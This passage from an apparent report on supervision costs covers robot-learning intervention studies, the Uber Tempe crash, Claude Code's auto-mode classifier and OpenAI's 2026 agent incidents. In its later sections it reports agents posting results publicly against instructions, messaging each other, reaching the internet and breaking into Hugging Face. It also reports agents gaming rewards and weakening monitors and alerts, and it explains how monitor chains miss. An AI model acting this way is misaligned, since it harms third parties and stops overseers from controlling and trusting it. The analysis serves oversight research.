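| Opening a drawer | 45 | 45 | 0 of 50 |

Corrections clearly matter, since SERL had 20 demonstrations and still failed every test on four of the six tasks. The perfect scores come from tests in which the objects always started in the same place. On five other tasks, where the starting positions varied, HIL-SERL averaged 81 per cent, ranging from 60 per cent for inserting a flexible tube to 90 per cent for picking out an eggplant.

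### Automating the corrections

AutoSERL gets its corrections from a single demonstration. It compares the arm's position with a short stretch of the demonstrated path that advances during the attempt. If the nearest point on that stretch lies ahead and is more than 2 centimetres away, the program moves the arm there. If the arm makes no progress near the object for 20 steps, the program backs it up to a safe point and replays the demonstrated contact. Once the robot succeeds in an episode with fewer than ten corrections, the program turns corrections off permanently. When Liu and colleagues left them on in the drawer task, performance peaked and then declined.

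Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene*, added a system that detects when the robot has stopped making progress. It estimates a value V for how close the robot is to completing the task, from 0 to 1, and adds up how far recent progress has fallen short of an expected rate ε:

R = (1 − V) × Σ γⁱ (ε − ΔVᵢ)

Here ΔVᵢ is the change in value i steps ago, and γ gives older steps less weight. Suppose ε is 0.02 and the robot makes no progress for five steps. Ignoring the discount, the shortfall is 0.1, so R is 0.08 if the robot is stuck at V = 0.2 but only 0.01 at V = 0.9. When a score based on R passes a threshold, the system looks up a similar failure in a memory of past interventions and steers the robot towards the good state that followed it.

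With HIL-SERL alone, the operator controlled the robot for 34.3 per cent of the steps in five tasks, and the trained robot succeeded in 81 per cent of tests. With UniIntervene added, the operator's share was 14.6 per cent and the success rate 88 per cent. Deng and colleagues summarise these relative changes as 57 per cent fewer interventions and 8.6 per cent higher success, where "interventions" means steps under human control, not separate takeovers. The robot succeeded seven more times in 100 tests, which could be chance, but the operator's share fell by about half or more on every task. That share covers only the training runs, so it leaves out the human effort that went into the memory of past interventions.

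UniIntervene's recovery modules stay fixed while the robot learns. *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) replaces them with a scheduler that learns during training when to give control to the robot's own policy, to a correction towards a demonstrated path, or to a task-specific program that can, for example, reopen the gripper and try a grasp again. The scheduler receives a small penalty each time it calls either helper. It must also sometimes let the robot's policy run without help, to test how good the policy has become. As the robot learned to move a ring, its own policy's share of control rose from 36 to 91 per cent.

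| System | Steps under human control | Success after training |
|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | 54.0% | 83.7% |
| UniIntervene | 18.8% | 83.7% |
| AutoSERL | 14.3% | 73.7% |
| UniIntervene++ | 0.8% | 89.7% |

Under UniIntervene++, the human and the automatic helpers together still controlled 56 per cent of the training steps, slightly more than the operator did under HIL-SERL. Lin and colleagues tested two tasks without the task-specific program, and the robot never succeeded in either. The 0.8 per cent does not include the work of preparing that program.

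AutoSERL needed a human because, on some tasks, its corrections alone produced no successes to learn from. For example, when the gripper closed without grasping the ring, AutoSERL returned the arm to the demonstrated path and continued without the ring.

Intervention rates from different experiments are hard to compare. The two UniIntervene papers come from the same laboratory and use the same model of robot arm, but HIL-SERL's operator controlled 30.5 per cent of the whiteboard-wiping steps in the first and 63.1 per cent in the second. How readily an operator takes over and how long they keep control may affect the rate as much as the learning method does. UniIntervene's rates for wiping and tube insertion are identical in both papers, so the second may have reused the first's results. If so, its comparison on those tasks is between different experiments.

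### When people step in, and whether it helps

Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, studied eight people supervising a simulated robot arm trained with HIL-SERL. All eight had experience controlling robots remotely, and each supervised three tasks. This produced about 200,000 steps, about 40,000 of them under human control.

The researchers trained a separate expert policy for each task and used its value estimates to judge every step. The quality of the robot's latest action was a poor predictor of whether a person would take over. People typically took over after the robot's estimated value had stopped rising or had fallen for several steps. A rule based on such stalls caught 61 per cent of interventions in held-out data, compared with 45 per cent for a rule based on single bad actions. But only 17.5 per cent of the stall rule's alarms coincided with an intervention, so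 people let most stalls pass. Participants had also been told to step in when the robot was failing or making too little progress, which favoured the stall rule.

The human's action had a higher estimated value than the robot's in 51.8 to 69.9 per cent of corrections. In the rest, the robot's action was estimated to be at least as good. On average, the human's corrections left the robot 3.2 times as many steps from its goal as the best action would have, while actions in demonstrations left it 1.9 times as many. In 30.1 per cent of takeovers, the robot ended up further from its goal than when the person took control.

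These figures measure progress, not safety. Pulling the arm back from a collision also moves it away from the goal, so it counts as lost progress. The participants had only two camera views and simplified controls, so they may have been clumsier than an operator standing beside a real robot.

If many corrections are poor, a robot shouldn't simply copy them. Q-OIL gives the robot a small bonus for actions like the human's, but keeps this bonus out of its estimates of later rewards. Otherwise the bonus would raise the value of the mistakes that led to the takeover. On a task in which two robot arms put a bottle into a backpack's side pocket, Q-OIL needed 17 takeovers, compared with 36 for a method that partly imitates the human. The share of steps under human control fell much less, from 25.2 to 18.1 per cent, because Q-OIL's takeovers lasted longer.

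### Twenty-four seconds in 131 minutes

UniIntervene++ took 131 minutes to learn the ring task, and the operator controlled 0.3 per cent of the steps, or about 24 seconds. At the rate measured for HIL-SERL, an operator would have controlled the robot for 51 of those minutes. UniIntervene++ saves nearly all of that manual work, but if the operator has to stay as a safety backstop, they must watch for 131 minutes in both cases. Lin and colleagues kept a person in that role and did not give the scheduler a way to call the operator.

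Gong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had similar results with a wheeled, two-armed robot in *Hierarchical Residual Policy Learning for Real-World Mobile Manipulation with Sparse Human Guidance*. They started from a policy trained on demonstrations and had the robot learn small corrections to it. The base and the arms had separate corrections, and the arms' correction took the base's into account. After 25 to 40 minutes of training per task, average success had risen from 39 to 75 per cent. The operator controlled 15 to 20 per cent of the steps early in training and 0 to 3 per cent near the end.

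This operator took over when failure was close but still avoidable, which requires constant attention even if takeovers are rare. Gong and colleagues state that every run needs a supervising operator and that their robot is not yet reliable enough to work around people unsupervised. Their training times also exclude the demonstrations, and the longest task required 200. If each took 40 seconds, half the time limit for an attempt, recording them would have taken over two hours, compared with 40 minutes of online training.

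The table compares the human effort that each study reports with the other work that people did.

| Study | Reported human effort | Other human work |
|---|---|---|
| UniIntervene | 14.6% of steps | Staying available for failures the system could not resolve |
| UniIntervene++ | 0.8% of steps | Acting as safety backstop |
| AutoSERL (original tests) | No live corrections | Labelling successes by hand |
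| Mobile robot | 15–20% of steps early on, 0–3% late | Supervising every run, moving objects between attempts |
| Q-OIL, two-armed tasks | 18.1% and 10.7% of steps | Watching, resetting the objects by hand |

None of these measures includes resets or reward labels. Putting a plug back on the table, for example, doesn't count as an intervention. Liu and colleagues do not say who reset the objects for AutoSERL or who stood by while it trained. Someone evidently judged its attempts, because the rewards came from manual labels.

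Resetting the scene can take more human time than taking over control of the robot. In one of Teegavarapu and colleagues' single-arm tasks, an episode lasted at most 200 steps, and the supervisor reset the scene by hand after each one. A run of 10,000 steps therefore needed about 50 or more resets. Suppose the robot takes ten steps a second, the operator controls a fifth of them, and a reset takes ten seconds. Takeovers would then take a little over three minutes, and resets more than eight.

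### Putting a price on each attempt

The robot arm in "Practice Is Not Free" resets its own scene by moving its cube back and forth, and a camera program judges success, so nobody has to watch between calls for help. Telrandhe and Sharma record three costs for every attempt: the time t, the total joint movement d (as a measure of wear) and the number of human interventions h. Their proposed scheduler would choose attempts to maximise

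Σ (G − λₜt − λ_d d − λₕh)

where G is the improvement in the robot's skill and the λs are prices set by the user. The policies in their experiment no longer learned, so a success took the place of an improvement.

When the robot called for help only if the cube was out of reach, each success took 50 seconds of robot time and 2.3 seconds of human time. When it also called after two failures in a row, each success took 57 seconds of robot time and 10.4 seconds of human time. Of those 10.4 seconds, retrieving cubes took 7.1, setting up took 2.5 and unnecessary calls under the added rule took only 0.8. A single repair took 130 seconds, more than half of the total human time under the added rule.

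The recorded data also illustrate how a scheduler could weigh human time against robot time. A requested reset took 8.8 seconds, and a success was valued at 50 seconds of robot time. If a second of human time counts as much as a second of robot time, calling for help is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of success by at least about 18 percentage points (8.8/50). The estimated benefit was negative at all ten points where the robot might have called, so the scheduler would never have called for help.

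This is the only system here that needed both little watching and little manual help. But its policies had finished learning before the experiment began, and dropping a small cube on a table is harmless. The ledger also has no entry for damage, and adding one would not rule out catastrophes, just as the fear penalty did not rule out deaths in Seaquest.

### Stalls or catastrophes?

Deng and colleagues conclude that the main drawback of this kind of training is slow, unproductive exploration, not catastrophic failure. Their results offer some support. UniIntervene, which reacts to stalls, reduced the operator's share of control by 57 per cent, compared with 28 per cent for a rival method that steps in when it predicts a failure. Liu and colleagues list four situations in which HIL-SERL needs a human, and only one, when the arm risks hitting an obstacle, is obviously dangerous. In the other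 three, the arm hovers around one spot, moves steadily away from the object, or gets stuck near its target.

However, none of these studies sorted the operator's takeovers by cause, which would have tested this directly. The researchers had also made catastrophes unlikely before training began. Teegavarapu and colleagues confined their robot's movements to a safe box, and AutoSERL's arms moved a centimetre or less per step. A robot that drops an eggplant or folds a towel badly can simply try again.

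The claim is plausible for time at the controls on such tasks, but less so for time spent watching. UniIntervene++ automates routine corrections, and the remaining human takeovers came mainly early in training, when the inexperienced policy could enter unsafe states. These takeovers account for very little control time, but a person has to stay with the robot in case another is needed. If nothing could go badly wrong, the operator could leave and deal with a stuck robot later.

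On dangerous tasks, a stall detector would miss much of the unsafe behavior, because a robot can act unsafely while making good progress. If it swings a knife past someone's hand on its way to the chopping board, its value still rises and the detector doesn't trigger. A recovery policy that relies on past interventions is also least reliable for new kinds of failure. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that human supervision remains important for rare, unsafe or unfamiliar failures. The bench-top results are good evidence that programs can take over most routine corrections, but they provide almost no evidence about how often a robot would cause serious harm if the operator left the room, because nobody tested this.

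### One person for many robots

An operator who rarely has to act could in principle supervise several robots. Telrandhe and Sharma cite Fleet-DAgger, a method that allocates one person's attention across a fleet. If each robot needs a person at the controls for a share u of the time, one person can serve at most 1/u robots. The limit is two robots at the 34.3 per cent measured for HIL-SERL, six at UniIntervene's 14.6 per cent and about 130 at UniIntervene++'s 0.77 per cent.

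These limits hold only if the robots never need help at the same moment and something reliably tells the person where to go. If ten robots each independently need help 2 per cent of the time, two or more will need it at once 1.6 per cent of the time, or about eight minutes in an eight-hour shift. Robots in the same building will often have trouble together, for instance when the lighting changes, which makes overlaps more common.

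In a fleet of machines that can't stop safely, such as remotely supervised cars, the emergency that the person was there to prevent could happen during those eight minutes.

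## What does supervision cost in self-driving cars and software agents?

An operator who trains a robot arm watches it for an hour or two. Safety drivers in test cars and programmers who use software agents may supervise for whole working days, and nearly everything they see is harmless. All these hours of supervision can still fail to prevent an accident, because people become less attentive when nothing goes wrong.

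### Attention over a long session

The longer people watch for rare signals, the more of them they miss, an effect psychologists call *vigilance decrement*. A recent measurement of something similar comes from Claude Code, the AI company Anthropic's software agent for writing and running programs on a user's computer. In its manual mode, the agent asks for permission before it runs a command, so the user has much the same job as the human in the Atari study.

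Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. In each session, the research vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which had no effect if approved. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent among testers who had already answered 50 or more requests.

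Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures compare different people. Those who got through 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start. The testers also knew that someone was evaluating them, though not what for, and they worked in a practice environment where mistakes had no consequences. A programmer with real files at stake might read more carefully. Even so, a supervisor who stops one dangerous command in seven is a weak safeguard, and the drop to one in twenty is large enough to matter.

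### A driver who was not watching the road

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed a woman walking across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat and was supposed to take over if needed. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, concluded in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because she was looking at her phone. The NTSB also reported that she had been operating the car for about 19 minutes.

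An attentive driver would probably have had time to act. Urbanism Next's *Preliminary Report Highway HWY18MH010*, a summary of the investigators' first findings, states that the car's radar and laser sensors first registered the pedestrian about six seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 43 miles per hour. It was then about 115 metres from her. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard, at 7 metres per second squared, stops from that speed in about 55 metres, so someone who noticed the woman three seconds later than the sensors did could still just have stopped. The road was dry and, according to the NTSB, lit by street lights.

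The driving system determined that it needed emergency braking only 1.3 seconds, or about 25 metres, before impact. It did not brake even then, because Uber had disabled emergency braking under computer control to make the car behave less erratically. The trade magazine Heavy Duty Trucking reports that the Volvo's factory-fitted collision warning and automatic braking were off as well. Uber got rid of the false alarms by switching off the automatic safeguards, which left the operator as the only safeguard. Designers face the same temptation when a learned overseer blocks too many harmless actions.

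The NTSB also found that an "inadequate safety culture" at Uber's self-driving division contributed to the crash. One crash isn't enough to establish how quickly attention fades, and a phone is a stronger distraction than boredom. But Uber paid for supervision throughout the drive and had none when it was needed.

### Advice for a car that has stopped

Robotaxi companies save on supervision mainly by removing the safety driver. Waymo's fleet, for example, drove 50 million driverless miles in three months of 2026. At 25 miles per hour, the average speed that Kalra and Paddock assumed for test cars, that is two million hours of driving. Putting a safety driver in each car would have required about 3,800 people working full-time for those three months.

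Remote staff have a different job, which is to advise cars that can't work out how to proceed, for instance because a lorry blocks the lane. The car stops or waits and sends its camera images to an adviser, who answers a question or suggests a route. The car then carries on driving itself. If cars needed such advice 2 per cent of the time (an illustrative figure), two million hours of driving would require 40,000 hours of advice, or fewer than 80 full-time jobs before allowing for breaks and busy periods.

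This saving is possible because a stopped car can wait for help. Before the Tempe crash, a remote adviser would have had at most six seconds to receive the images, understand them and respond, and would have had to be watching that car already. A company that replaces safety drivers with remote advisers therefore relies on the car's own software to prevent crashes. The number of cars per adviser measures how often the cars get stuck, but it is little evidence of how often they would hit someone.

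These cars are also not model-free learners, the report's original subject. Engineers usually combine learned perception with predictions of how other road users will move, a planner and hand-written rules. Companies can train and test much of that software on recorded drives. The cars illustrate what it costs to watch a machine in a dangerous setting, but their staffing doesn't show how many people would be needed to supervise an agent learning to drive by trial and error.

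### Ninety-seven approvals in a hundred

Users of Claude Code approve 97 per cent of permission requests, according to Anthropic. Most of the commands are probably safe, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading them. However, the same users reject 39 per cent of the plans that the agent presents before it starts a larger task. A plan arrives once and concerns what the user wants, whereas permission requests can arrive dozens or hundreds of times a day.

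Many users avoid permission requests altogether. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips all permission checks. Nearly half of the active users of the command-line version have written a rule that approves some shell commands in advance, and most of those rules are broad enough to let almost any program run. No human is then overseeing the agent, though the user may still think it is supervised.

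*How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes Anthropic's answer, a learned overseer called auto mode. Some actions, such as reading files or editing them inside the project, go ahead without a check. A language model checks the rest before they take effect. It first gives a quick yes-or-no verdict, erring on the side of blocking. If that verdict is to block, the model reasons about the action at length before deciding. The model sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't talk it into approving something.

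Anthropic measured both steps on ordinary commands from its own employees, on 52 real cases in which an agent went beyond what the user wanted, and on 1,000 invented attempts to leak data.

| Check | Ordinary commands blocked | Real overreach missed | Invented leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick verdict only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both steps | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second step reduces needless blocks about twentyfold but more than doubles the share of dangerous actions that get through. With 52 cases, the true miss rate for real overreach could be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent. The cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so they leave out overreach that nobody noticed.

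In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified that a command would delete or overwrite something but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A user who asks an agent to tidy up some code, for example, has not necessarily agreed to have its history erased. Judging what a user has agreed to is harder to learn than the edge of the forbidden zone in Pong, because the same command can be harmless for one user and catastrophic for another.

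When the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually looks for another way to do the task, so a false positive does little harm. But an agent that keeps trying may also find a harmful action that the classifier doesn't block, as the Road Runner agent did. Auto mode limits these attempts by returning control to the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

### The classifier against the testers

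Of the commands shown to the 1,053 testers, auto mode blocked 937, or 89 per cent, while the testers blocked 143. Auto mode blocked 800 that a tester had approved, and testers blocked only six that it had allowed. Keeping the human as a second check would have caught 943 in total, raising the catch rate by about half a percentage point, but would have kept every interruption. Auto mode's catch rate did not fall as sessions grew longer.

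This is strong evidence against inattentive approval, which is what most users seem to give, but weaker evidence about careful review. Anthropic had earlier described switching from careful approval of each action to the classifier as arguably a step backwards, and it still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to working systems themselves. Anthropic also designed the study and sells the product.

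The classifier misses more on harder tests. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into real coding sessions, and the classifier missed 12 per cent of them at first and 7 per cent after Anthropic had strengthened it. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports a stress test with 128 deliberately ambiguous requests, in which 81 per cent of the risky actions went ahead. Many of these were file edits, which the classifier never checks. The account is second-hand and the scenarios were chosen to be difficult, so the figure can't be used as an everyday miss rate, but it does show how much the rate depends on who chooses the test.

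### Reinforcement learning with real tools

Developers train a language model to predict text, then use reinforcement learning to improve it at particular tasks. The state is the text so far, including the output of any commands, and the action is the next piece of text, which may be a command. A grader scores the finished attempt, and training makes the model more likely to produce what it wrote in high-scoring attempts. Much of this training is model-free, since no part of it learns to predict what a command will do to a computer. The commands usually run in a *sandbox*, an isolated virtual computer, but a sandbox often needs some connection to shared services, for example to install software.

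The argument that a model-free agent can't learn of a danger before encountering it applies only partly to agents built on language models. Their training text includes a lot about what commands do and which of them are crimes. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes agents that wrote, before an attack on another company's computers, that the attack was probably outside their permission. Some then refused to take part, and others continued. An agent's knowledge of a danger does not protect anyone if training has rewarded the agent for continuing anyway.

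OpenAI has published unusually detailed accounts of what its agents did in 2026 when nobody stopped them in time. The accounts cover internal use, evaluation and training.

### An upload that nobody could take back

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a model designed to work alone for very long periods behaved in limited internal use. In one internal evaluation, the model worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It was told to post the results only to the company's internal messaging service, but it also submitted them to the contest's public website. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later record-breaking entries cite it.

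The leaked material was only a training technique, but closing the submission would have come just as late if it had been a password or a patient's records. Closing a submission does not undo the disclosure, and only a check before the upload could have prevented it.

OpenAI paused internal access to the model and added a monitor that reads the whole sequence of actions, because steps that look acceptable one at a time can add up to something a person would never approve. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user. To test it, OpenAI recreated some situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones minor. OpenAI notes that a model does not always repeat its earlier behaviour in a recreated situation, so an uneventful replay may mean only that the model acted differently.

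OpenAI then restored limited access and reported no serious breach of the safeguards in the following weeks. It published this account on 20 July, the day its investigators traced a break-in at another company to a different group of its agents.

### Sixty-eight days

The other company was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The break-in began during a test of how well several OpenAI models could exploit software flaws. For the test, they had fewer safeguards than the models customers use. The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access, but OpenAI's timeline shows that both restrictions had failed in training weeks earlier.

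| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | In a training run, an agent leaves a message for other agents |
| 26 May | An agent reaches the internet without permission |
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices messages and internet access |
| 4–8 July | Agents overload a shared service; OpenAI repairs it and evaluations resume |
| 11 July | Agents run their own commands on Hugging Face's servers |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in |
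| 19 July | A security alert at OpenAI starts the investigation that uncovers the agents |

The alert came 68 days after the first message and eight days after the agents began running commands at Hugging Face. By then they had reached dozens of its servers and obtained credentials and some private data. OpenAI states that its own customers' data and products were unaffected. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and was told they had already been cancelled.

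A team had already noticed the behaviour in late May, but it did not convey the significance to the leaders who handled the overloaded service in July, and those leaders did not know about the agents' messages. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such warnings that the company missed or did not act on. More monitoring time would not have helped with a warning that someone had already seen.

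The company already used language models to monitor the written reasoning of many agents in training and of most of the coding agents its employees used, but it had not turned this monitoring on for the evaluations in question.

Training had probably made the agents' behaviour worse. In a run that contributed to the main model, OpenAI later found that agents increasingly searched for hidden files and probed the limits of their tools, and that the reward reinforced this. The evaluation also included 198 tasks, out of 898, that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved, which gave agents an incentive to look for illegitimate ways to earn the reward. These tasks made up 93 per cent of those that the agents discussed with one another.

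METR and Redwood Research, two independent research groups, published their own analysis of the incident. But Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI had asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July. Outsiders have to rely mainly on the company's own account of the missed warnings in May and June.

Anthropic's models have caused similar trouble. Mint's *When AI goes rogue* reports that both companies have acknowledged breaches of other organisations' systems during evaluation exercises.

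### The price of stopping a training run

In August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it planned to release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) attributes the pause to the Hugging Face incident and to early evidence that the next model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities. The largest planned run stayed on hold longer, and OpenAI said the work on safer environments caused significant costs and delays.

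In the next incident, which happened during training, a model reached the live internet on 20 September from an environment that was supposed to be isolated. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that a monitor flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later. OpenAI then stopped training its most advanced models for 11 days and resumed on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*. An estimate of supervision costs that counts only reviewers' wages would omit the delay for repairs, which was much more expensive than the few minutes of human attention needed to catch the breach.

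OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September during the pause, went further and proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run with a frontier model. Ideally, these would be *safety cases*, the evidence-based arguments about risk that industries such as aviation and nuclear power use. OpenAI calls this an aspiration for now, because each new level of ability brings behaviour that is hard to foresee. By November, OpenAI had adopted the position, in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), that frontier training should have no live internet access. That removes some dangers from the environment, so nobody has to watch for them, but it also prevents models from learning from real websites and services.

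### Machines that watch and people who get paged

OpenAI's expanded monitoring uses people only at the end of a chain of programs. Diario TI's *OpenAI: su monitoreo habría alertado 30 horas antes del caso Hugging Face* describes the steps:

- Small classifiers look for worrying patterns in the model's internal activity as it works. OpenAI has tuned them to miss as little as possible, at the cost of many false alarms.
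- A language model reads the agent's recent reasoning and actions in the flagged cases, and in a random 5 per cent of the rest.
- An investigating agent examines the full record, and in sensitive settings another automated check compares it with network logs.
- If the evidence still points to a serious problem, the system alerts a person.

In August, Help Net Security reported that this kind of monitoring added an estimated 20 per cent to the computing used to run the monitored models. That is expensive at OpenAI's scale, but no human workforce could read everything the agents write.

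For the most severe alerts, the responders at the end of the chain must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This rule is better than the one in Claude Code's manual mode, because an overworked or uncertain responder stops the agent, while a tired user who clicks through a permission request lets it continue. Frequent false alarms could still wear responders down, especially if each one halts an expensive training run.

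Most of this monitoring reviews actions after they happen. OpenAI also aims to issue each alert within 30 minutes of a concern, so if a responder takes the full 30 minutes as well, an agent may have had an hour to act. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report, describes a central control that can then stop a model's output within 35 seconds. This is fast enough to stop a disaster that takes many steps. When OpenAI replayed the July incident with its new monitors, they raised the alarm about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped, more than 30 hours before the break-in at Hugging Face. The process would have been too slow to stop the public upload. Preventing harms that take a single step still requires checking each action before it takes effect, as auto mode does.

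Agents can also interfere with their monitors. In October, OpenAI disclosed that agents working on two internal coding tasks had weakened its monitoring system and turned off some of its alerts. Ghaffary (2026), in *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior*, reports that the company had no satisfying explanation yet and was still assessing whether its models had a wider tendency to avoid monitoring. *Q&A with William Saunders* raises this danger for any overseer that is part of the agent's environment, which includes a monitor running on the same computers the agents are asked to program.

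### Incidents without a comparison group

The Hugging Face incident shows that a group of agents can break into another company without anyone telling them to. Estimating how often this happens would also require knowing how many comparable runs had no such incident. The number of known incidents is a poor guide to the trend too, because it depends on how closely companies monitor their training, and those that monitor less may report fewer incidents for that reason alone.

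Better monitoring may explain why the time to detection fell from 68 days to 15 minutes between the two breaches, but this compares only two events, with different models and different behaviour, and monitors were running in only one of them. The replay of the July incident is a closer comparison because it uses the same recorded actions. However, OpenAI had by then improved its monitors specifically to catch the kinds of behaviour that had occurred, and Diario TI notes that no independent validation has appeared. Monitors built to catch past attacks may miss new ones, as the overseer in Road Runner did.

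Among sessions from real use that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. But users chose the mode themselves, and they may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so they don't give the overall rate of harm in either mode. The experiment with the testers is much better evidence, because the people and the classifier judged the same commands.

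OpenAI ran one such comparison after the July incident, using a test it built to measure how often a model compromises computer systems during the same evaluation. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software that surround it in ChatGPT. This suggests that the bare evaluation setting contributed a great deal to the incident, though the evidence is a single test that the company designed afterwards.

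Another missing number is the first classifiers' recall, the share of real problems they flag, which could be estimated from the random 5 per cent of unflagged activity. Suppose the classifiers flag 140 real problems in a month, and the reviewing model finds three more in the random sample. Three problems in 5 per cent of the unflagged activity suggests about 60 in all of it, so recall would be about 70 per cent (140 out of 200). With only three cases in the sample, the estimate would be very rough, and it would leave out every problem that the reviewing model also failed to recognise.

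## What is scalable oversight, and which supervision costs can it reduce?

In OpenAI's chain of monitors, people step in only when the programs have found a serious problem. Researchers have spent a decade looking for ways like this to supervise AI with limited human judgement. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) named scalable oversight as one of five practical research problems about accidents with AI. The problem arises when the real objective is too expensive to evaluate often. The methods proposed since then can greatly reduce the cost of grading what an agent has done, but they do much less to stop a harmful action before the agent takes it.

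### A robot that cleans an office

Suppose a robot is learning to clean an office, and its designers want to know how happy the user would be with each attempt after a three-hour inspection. Inspecting 10,000 attempts would take 30,000 hours, or about 15 working years. The designers therefore have to train the robot on signals that are quicker to collect, such as whether the user looks pleased or whether any dirt is visible. A robot rewarded only for a lack of visible dirt may learn to hide the dirt under a rug.

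*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* frames scalable oversight as *semi-supervised reinforcement learning*. The agent sees its true reward on only a small fraction of steps or episodes, but the aim is still to do well on all of them. It may see the reward at random moments or request it where it expects to learn the most. The agent could ignore the episodes where it doesn't see the reward, but then it would learn very slowly.

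It is better for the robot to look for *proxies*, signals that predict the true reward but are easier to obtain, and to learn when to trust them. After a few full inspections, the robot might learn that the user's answer to "is the room clean?" predicts the result well, and later that a camera check for dirt predicts it nearly as well. If the user inspected 1 per cent of the attempts, the 30,000 hours would fall to 300. The inspections also give the robot a reason not to hide dirt, because the user's answer would no longer predict the true reward if the user were pleased with a dirty room.

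Amodei and colleagues treated dangerous exploration as a separate problem. They considered having a person check risky actions, but warned that an agent may explore too much or too quickly for anyone to keep up. The agent would also have to recognise which actions were risky and find something safe to do while it waited for the check.

### Judgements that nobody can make unaided

The term has since widened. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) argues that with artificial general intelligence the issue becomes safety rather than human effort, because people may be unable to tell whether the system is deceiving them. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) includes both the cost of frequent evaluation and the difficulty of evaluating complex behaviour. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) mentions only the difficulty, and defines the field as supervising models whose capabilities or knowledge exceed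 the supervisor's.

Supervisors who lack time need different help from those who lack ability. The office user can recognise a clean room but doesn't have time to inspect every attempt. Someone who can't read code gains little from having more time to check it. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) studies such people in "vibe coding", where a user describes a program in ordinary language and an AI system writes it. A method that helps them judge the program correctly may well take more human time per judgement.

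Researchers test such methods by *sandwiching*, which *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) made the basis of a research programme. Non-experts use the method being tested to supervise a model on a task they couldn't do or check alone, and the researchers compare the result with what experts would have achieved.

*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) asks what a human overseer should do when a system trained this way appears to misbehave. The overseer can stop the system, but stopping everything they don't understand would lose the benefit of the system's greater knowledge, while deferring to it would mean they no longer act as a safeguard.

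### Learning a reward from comparisons

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained agents that never saw a reward from their environment. Three processes run at the same time:

1. The agent acts, and a program selects pairs of video clips of its behaviour, each one to two seconds long.
2. A person says which clip is better, or that they are equally good. If the person can't compare them, the program discards the pair.
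3. A reward model learns to predict these choices, and a standard model-free algorithm trains the agent on the rewards it predicts.

If R₁ and R₂ are the total predicted rewards in two clips, the model's predicted chance that the person prefers the first is

P = e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

If two clips have total predicted rewards of 2 and 1, the chance that a person prefers the first is 73 per cent. The program also assumes that people answer at random 10 per cent of the time, so one surprising answer doesn't change the model too much. It trains several reward models and asks people about the clips on which the models disagree most, although in some tasks this worked worse than choosing clips at random.

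Agents trained on 700 human comparisons per task did nearly as well on simulated robotics tasks as agents trained on the true reward. Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each, were more mixed. In Qbert, the agent never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of the game are confusing. A simulated robot also learned to do backflips without a hand-written reward function, from 900 comparisons that took less than an hour of human time.

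Each comparison took three to five seconds. In a racing game, an agent learned to keep level with other cars over 4 million frames from about 1,300 comparisons, or roughly an hour and a half of work. Judging every frame at the speed of the Pong labelling would have taken nearly 900 hours. People can also judge the clips later, replay them or divide them among several workers. The method therefore requires fewer judgements and less live attention.

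But people have to keep supplying comparisons as the agent changes. When Christiano and colleagues used only comparisons from the start of training, their Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, because the reward model had captured only part of the goal. This led to extremely long rallies. The learned overseer in Road Runner similarly failed because it had learned only from early play.

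### Agents that help people judge other agents

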